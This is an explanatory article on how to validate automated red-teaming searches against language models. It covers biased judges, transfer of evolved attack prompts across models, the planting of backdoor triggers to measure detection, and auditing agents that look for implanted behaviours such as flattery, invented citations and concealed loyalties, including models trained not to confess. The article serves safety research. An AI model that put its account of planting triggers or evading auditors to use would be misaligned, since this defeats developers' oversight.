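It is often better to use the labels directly. Suppose the judge flagged 420 of the 1,000 answers. People label a random 100 of those and find 43 harmful, then label a random 100 of the other 580 and find 3 harmful. The estimated success rate is

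0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.03 = 0.198,

or about 20%. The three approaches compare as follows:

| Use of 200 human labels | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's error rates, then correct | 13 points |
| Label 200 random answers and ignore the judge | 5.5 points |
| Label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers | 4.6 points |

The correction does worst because this judge is inaccurate on prompts with the motif. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to beat plain human labelling. If the judge is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

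### A second judge, hidden prompts and blind labels

A held-out judge is one whose scores the search never used. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), for example, the attacker trained against one classifier, and GPT-4o scored the final results. The researchers compared GPT-4o with three human annotators on 132 answers and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect).

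A lower success rate under the held-out judge may only mean that this judge is stricter, so the comparison has to include prompts without the motif. If success rates are 60% with the motif and 40% without it under the original judge, but 30% for both under the held-out judge, the motif's advantage depended on the original judge. If the held-out rates are instead 45% and 30%, the motif has kept its relative advantage. Once investigators revise the search to improve scores under the held-out judge, that judge is no longer held out.

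Hiding the attack prompt keeps the motif from influencing the judge directly. Many answers are hard to interpret on their own, so the judge can receive the plain request without the motif or any other part of the attack, as the human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. The answer may still echo the motif. To test whether this changes the judge's scores, investigators can take answers that people have rated harmless, add the motif's wording or framing, and have the judge score both versions. The target plays no part in this test, so any consistent change comes from the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

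Human labels remain necessary, and Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. Labellers shouldn't know the judge's verdict or which group an answer came from. Details in an answer, such as a mention of lighthouses, may reveal its group, so replacing them before labelling can help.

The sample needs to include answers that the judge passed as harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged answers, so its labels don't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. If a motif leads the target to give harmful answers in a form the judge doesn't recognise, the search will discard that motif, and someone who reads only the winners won't learn of it.

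### What agreement between judges establishes

One objection is that these checks only replace one biased judge with another. Language models and people both have biases, and they can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the target was willing to comply, so they could label instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. Someone concerned only with practical danger would label some of those answers differently.

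A verdict that two judges agree on isn't peculiar to one of them, but it may still be wrong, because judges can make the same mistakes. If two judges each flag 10% of harmless answers and their errors are independent, they will both flag only 1% of those answers. If they make the same errors, they will both flag 10%, and requiring the second judge to agree removes none of the false positives.

Judges often make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Three of the four judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models agreed with their verifier slightly less often than the best of the three alone (88.1% against 89.3%). *Optimizing the Score,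 Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that judges on a panel can share a preference for long or familiar-sounding text, and that repeated optimisation against the panel can expose their shared blind spots.

Disagreement between judges is easier to interpret than agreement. If two judges apply the same definition of harm and give different verdicts on an answer, at least one is wrong, so these answers are good candidates for human labeling.

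Fortunately, testing a motif doesn't require a neutral judge. If the judge has the same error rates with and without the motif, then

observed difference = (*t* − *f*) × true difference.

A judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones would shrink a real 20-point effect to 12 points, but on average it would show no effect where none exists. Investigators need to establish that the motif doesn't change the judge's error rates, which they can check by labelling answers from both groups under one written definition of harm.

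## Testing on other targets and on planted weaknesses

The tests so far cover only the model that the search attacked. Investigators can replay the finished prompts on other models to find out how widely a weakness is shared. This takes much less computation than the crossed design, which repeats the whole search for every target. Replay on a new model also avoids the winner's curse, because the search didn't select the prompts by their scores on that model.

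Success rates alone can still mislead, so every model should also receive matched prompts without the motif. These invented results show why:

| Target | With the motif | Matched prompts without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 15% | The motif works |
| Model B | 38% | 14% | The motif works here too |
| Model C | 45% | 44% | The request succeeds in any form, or the judge is lenient |
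| Model D | 16% | 15% | The motif has little or no effect |
| Model E | 1% | 1% | The model refuses nearly everything, so a small effect would not show |

Model C has the highest success rate, although the motif adds almost nothing there.

If the motif raises success on many models, they may have learned the same weakness from overlapping training data, or the framing may work on almost any model that follows instructions. The judge could also be the cause, because one judge usually scores every target and can make the same mistake on each. Related targets provide less evidence, since five fine-tuned versions of one base model are closer to one observation than to five.

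A motif that works on only one model may still be a real weakness that the developer needs to fix. It may also fail on other models only because the surrounding text evolved to suit the original target. An insertion test on each model would show whether this is the case.

### From Llama 3.1 to six other models

In the ToxSearch experiments, Shelar and Desell collected 437 of the best prompts from ten searches against Llama 3.1 8B and sent each prompt once to each of six other models. Google's Perspective API rated the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. The average score on Llama 3.1 had been 0.342.

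| New target | Average toxicity | Drop | Invalid answers, mostly refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 30% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 44% | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 45% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 54% | 43.9% |

The prompts lost roughly a third to a half of their effect when transferred to other models. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe transfer as strongest within the Llama family, but the measurements don't support this. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest average, and Llama 3.2 1B did about as well as Phi and Gemma. Both Llama models refused far more often than the others, so differences in safety training may have mattered more than model family.

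The drops are probably overstated. Each score on Llama 3.1 came from a single answer, and the researchers selected the prompts for their high scores. When the same prompt appeared more than once, they kept its highest score. If a replay on Llama 3.1 had averaged 0.27, for example, the drop would be 11% for Qwen and 41% for Llama 3.2 3B. Sending the 437 prompts to Llama 3.1 again would have shown whether the drops were overstated.

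### Between generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran three searches against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed the prompts found against each generation on the others. The searches used a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, with cells defined by attack strategy, text encoding and category of harm. Llama 3.1 8B was the judge.

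The first version of the paper reported that attacks from other generations succeeded 44 to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14 to 18% on Gemma 4. Those figures counted every answer that wasn't a refusal. In November 2026, Mitra changed the definition so that the judge also had to label the answer harmful, and the rates fell sharply:

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to prompts evolved on the same model | 21.3% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
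| Harmful answers to prompts from other generations | 4.7–7.9% | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Any non-refusal to prompts from other generations | 49–52% | 44–46% | 14–18% |
| Harmful answers to the original requests, without evolution | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, prompts that had evolved against other generations did worse than the plain requests. The comparison isn't matched, since many cells required an encoding such as Base64, which a model may fail to read. Still, these results give no sign of a generally effective attack. Sampling luck probably explains less of the drop here than in ToxSearch, because Mitra ran the Gemma models at temperature 0.

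A theme can recur on a new model even if the old prompts don't work there. Fresh searches found harmful misinformation in 80% of that category's cells on Gemma 3 and 53% on Gemma 4, but only 2.4% of all the prompts from Gemma 3 succeeded on Gemma 4. Misinformation made up about a seventh of the grid, so at most about 17% of its prompts transferred, even if they accounted for every success. Gemma 4 seems to share Gemma 3's weakness in this area but to resist most of the specific prompts that exploited it.

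The category results depend on the judge, however. Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, check 46 high-scoring answers that the original judge had labelled harmful. The larger model also labelled 34 of them harmful, including 18 of the 21 about cybercrime and 6 of the 9 about misinformation, but only 5 of the 10 about copyright. The first version had reported 100% success for copyright in every generation, and the corrected rates are 16 to 34%. Chance also affects the results, since the copyright rate on Gemma 4 was 2.8% in two searches and 69.4% in the third.

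### Planting a weakness and searching for it

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary target's real weaknesses, so researchers can't count how many a search misses. They can get around this by planting a weakness themselves. They fine-tune a copy of a model on examples in which a chosen word, theme or situation, called the trigger, leads to a particular failure, and mix in ordinary examples so that the model otherwise behaves normally. The planted weakness is often called a backdoor or trojan.

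The comparison needs a clean copy with the same fine-tuning except for the link between trigger and failure. The untouched original is a poorer control, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by itself. Investigators then run the same search, with the same mutator, seeds and judge, against many planted and clean copies. They measure

- *s*, the share of planted copies on which the search reports the planted motif, and
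- *f*, the share of clean copies on which it reports the same motif.

Suppose a proportion π of the motifs under suspicion are real. By Bayes' theorem,

P(real | reported) = π*s* / [π*s* + (1 − π)*f*].

For example, if the search reports the motif on 60 of 100 copies with the planted weakness and 5 of 100 clean copies, and one in five suspected motifs is real, we can estimate how often a reported motif is real. At those rates, among 1,000 suspected motifs, the search would report 120 of the 200 real ones and 40 of the 800 others. A reported motif would be real with probability 120/160, or 75%.

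That figure depends heavily on the report rate for the clean copies. Five reports out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 11%, which puts the probability between about 57% and 90%. Investigators also need other evidence to estimate π, such as the share of earlier motifs that passed replacement and insertion tests. Without it, they can calculate the result for several values of π.

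One planted motif isn't enough, because *s* and *f* both depend on how often the mutator writes it. Here are invented rates for three motifs, again with π at 20%:

| How often the mutator writes the motif | Reported on planted copies | Reported on clean copies | Probability it is real if reported | Probability it is real if not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |
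| Sometimes | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Rarely | 10% | 0.5% | 83% | 18% |

If the mutator rarely writes a motif, finding it in the search results is strong evidence of a real weakness, but not finding it only lowers the probability from 20% to 18%. For a motif that the mutator writes all the time, absence is more informative than presence. A neutral run can show which row a natural motif most resembles.

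Researchers also need to confirm that the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fixed its criteria for this in advance. A planted model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and researchers had to be confident that this rate was at least 20 percentage points above the clean model's. Only 7 of 13 models passed. If a search had missed the behaviours in the other six, the reason might have been that the planting failed.

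### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that showed how differently a search can perform on two reasonable measures. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Contestants received all 100 outputs but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

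Even simple evolutionary algorithms easily found strings that produced the outputs, and the winning method scored 0.987 out of 1 on this measure. Its strings scored only 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers, and random sentences in a similar style would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental overlap. The later *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the best result was only 0.027 above a random baseline.

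The contestants' strings were effective attacks, since they made the model produce harmful text. But a search can succeed almost every time without revealing the planted weakness. We also can't tell from the scores whether the successful strings would have worked without the planting, because the rules didn't require contestants to try them on the original Pythia models.

Recovery is poor partly because a planted trigger may not be the best way to produce its output. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, started a gradient search from the known triggers. In the practice model, the search stayed at the planted trigger only 5.5% of the time. In the model used for the smaller final contest, which the organisers had trained to resist such searches, it stayed 33% of the time. Otherwise it moved to a string that worked better,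 so a search that follows the score would tend to leave the planted trigger even after finding it.

### Deciding whether a search found the trigger

Requiring the exact trigger would be too strict. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and tested random selections of its tokens. A single token set off the behaviour about half the time in the smallest Gemma 3 model. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also set off the planted behaviour in its models.

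Counting every phrase similar to the trigger as a success would be too generous, though. For one model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked a group of phrases close to the trigger above all others. None of them produced the planted behaviour, although they could help a person guess the trigger.

It is better to define a hit by its effect. A reported motif counts if inserting it into new prompts produces the planted behaviour in the planted copy but not in the clean copy. Its resemblance to the trigger can be scored separately.

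These tests often use too few clean models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 25%. If a fifth of scanned models had backdoors, the share of detections that were correct could be anywhere from 47% to 100%.

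### Audits of models with implanted behaviours

In more recent tests, investigators have to work out what is wrong with a model without being told which behaviour to look for. In the largest, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring one country's interests. They used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, listing ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

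With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for those that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training.

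All 56 models had an implanted behaviour, so these results estimate *s* but not *f*. An agent that listed flattery among its ten guesses every time would succeed on all the flattery models without having learned anything about them. The investigator's habits can therefore be mistaken for detection, as a mutator's can in a prompt search. The agents were also open to suggestion. Among those given access to transcripts from another auditing tool, Petri, half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

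Telling an auditor that a model may have no hidden behaviour isn't enough to make the test neutral. The instructions in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) allow the auditor to answer that there is none, but they also tell it to be decisive and name the most likely behaviour even on weak evidence, which probably increases false alarms.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, did measure both rates. They fine-tuned eight models with known attacks and five with harmless data, and had Claude Sonnet 4 audit each one 20 times with each set of tools. Its ability to detect the attacks depended on what it could see:

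| Auditor's access | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | Probability that an alarm is correct, if 20% of models are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 26% |
| All tools, including the training data | 56.2% | 93% |

A prompt search is closer to the first row, since it normally has access only to the target's answers. Many of these attacks stayed hidden until the auditor used the right cipher, trigger or instruction, which it usually learned from the training data. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes covered only five models.

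Egler and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to real weaknesses that harmless fine-tuning had created by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise note that their agents may report faults that Llama already had. A motif reported on a clean copy therefore needs replay and insertion tests before it counts as a mistake. If it works in those tests, it is a natural weakness and a poor choice for planting.

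### Planted and natural weaknesses differ

Natural weaknesses of this kind are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 in 56 models that nobody had deliberately tampered with. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of them. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of an earlier competition, up to 40% of 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Both studies predate today's chatbots, but they show that a method can do well on planted weaknesses and miss most natural ones.

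Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones for several reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on models memorising the examples used to plant the backdoor, and a natural weakness may have no such examples. Planted triggers also tend to be simple. Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), methods for reconstructing triggers can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same result or a trigger looks like ordinary data. Natural weaknesses in language models probably often have both properties.

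Planted weaknesses can also be harder to find than natural ones. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, a mutator that writes fluent English may never produce it. Developers sometimes train test models to hide the planted behaviour, whereas natural weaknesses have not been deliberately hidden. Many different wordings may also trigger a natural weakness, which gives a search more chances to find it.

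The choice of planting method can therefore change the calculated probability that a reported motif is real. With *f* at 5% and π at 20%, that probability would be 72% using the results from AuditBench's easier models and 53% using those from its harder models.

Investigators can narrow this gap by planting weaknesses that resemble the suspected one. If role play seems to raise the failure rate from 10% to 30%, the planted weakness should have an effect of about that size, because selection would find a trigger that works 95% of the time much more easily. The planted motif should also be about as common in the mutator's neutral output as the suspected one, and the model should respond to varied wordings of it. Using several planting methods and reporting the results for each would show how much the estimate depends on the method.
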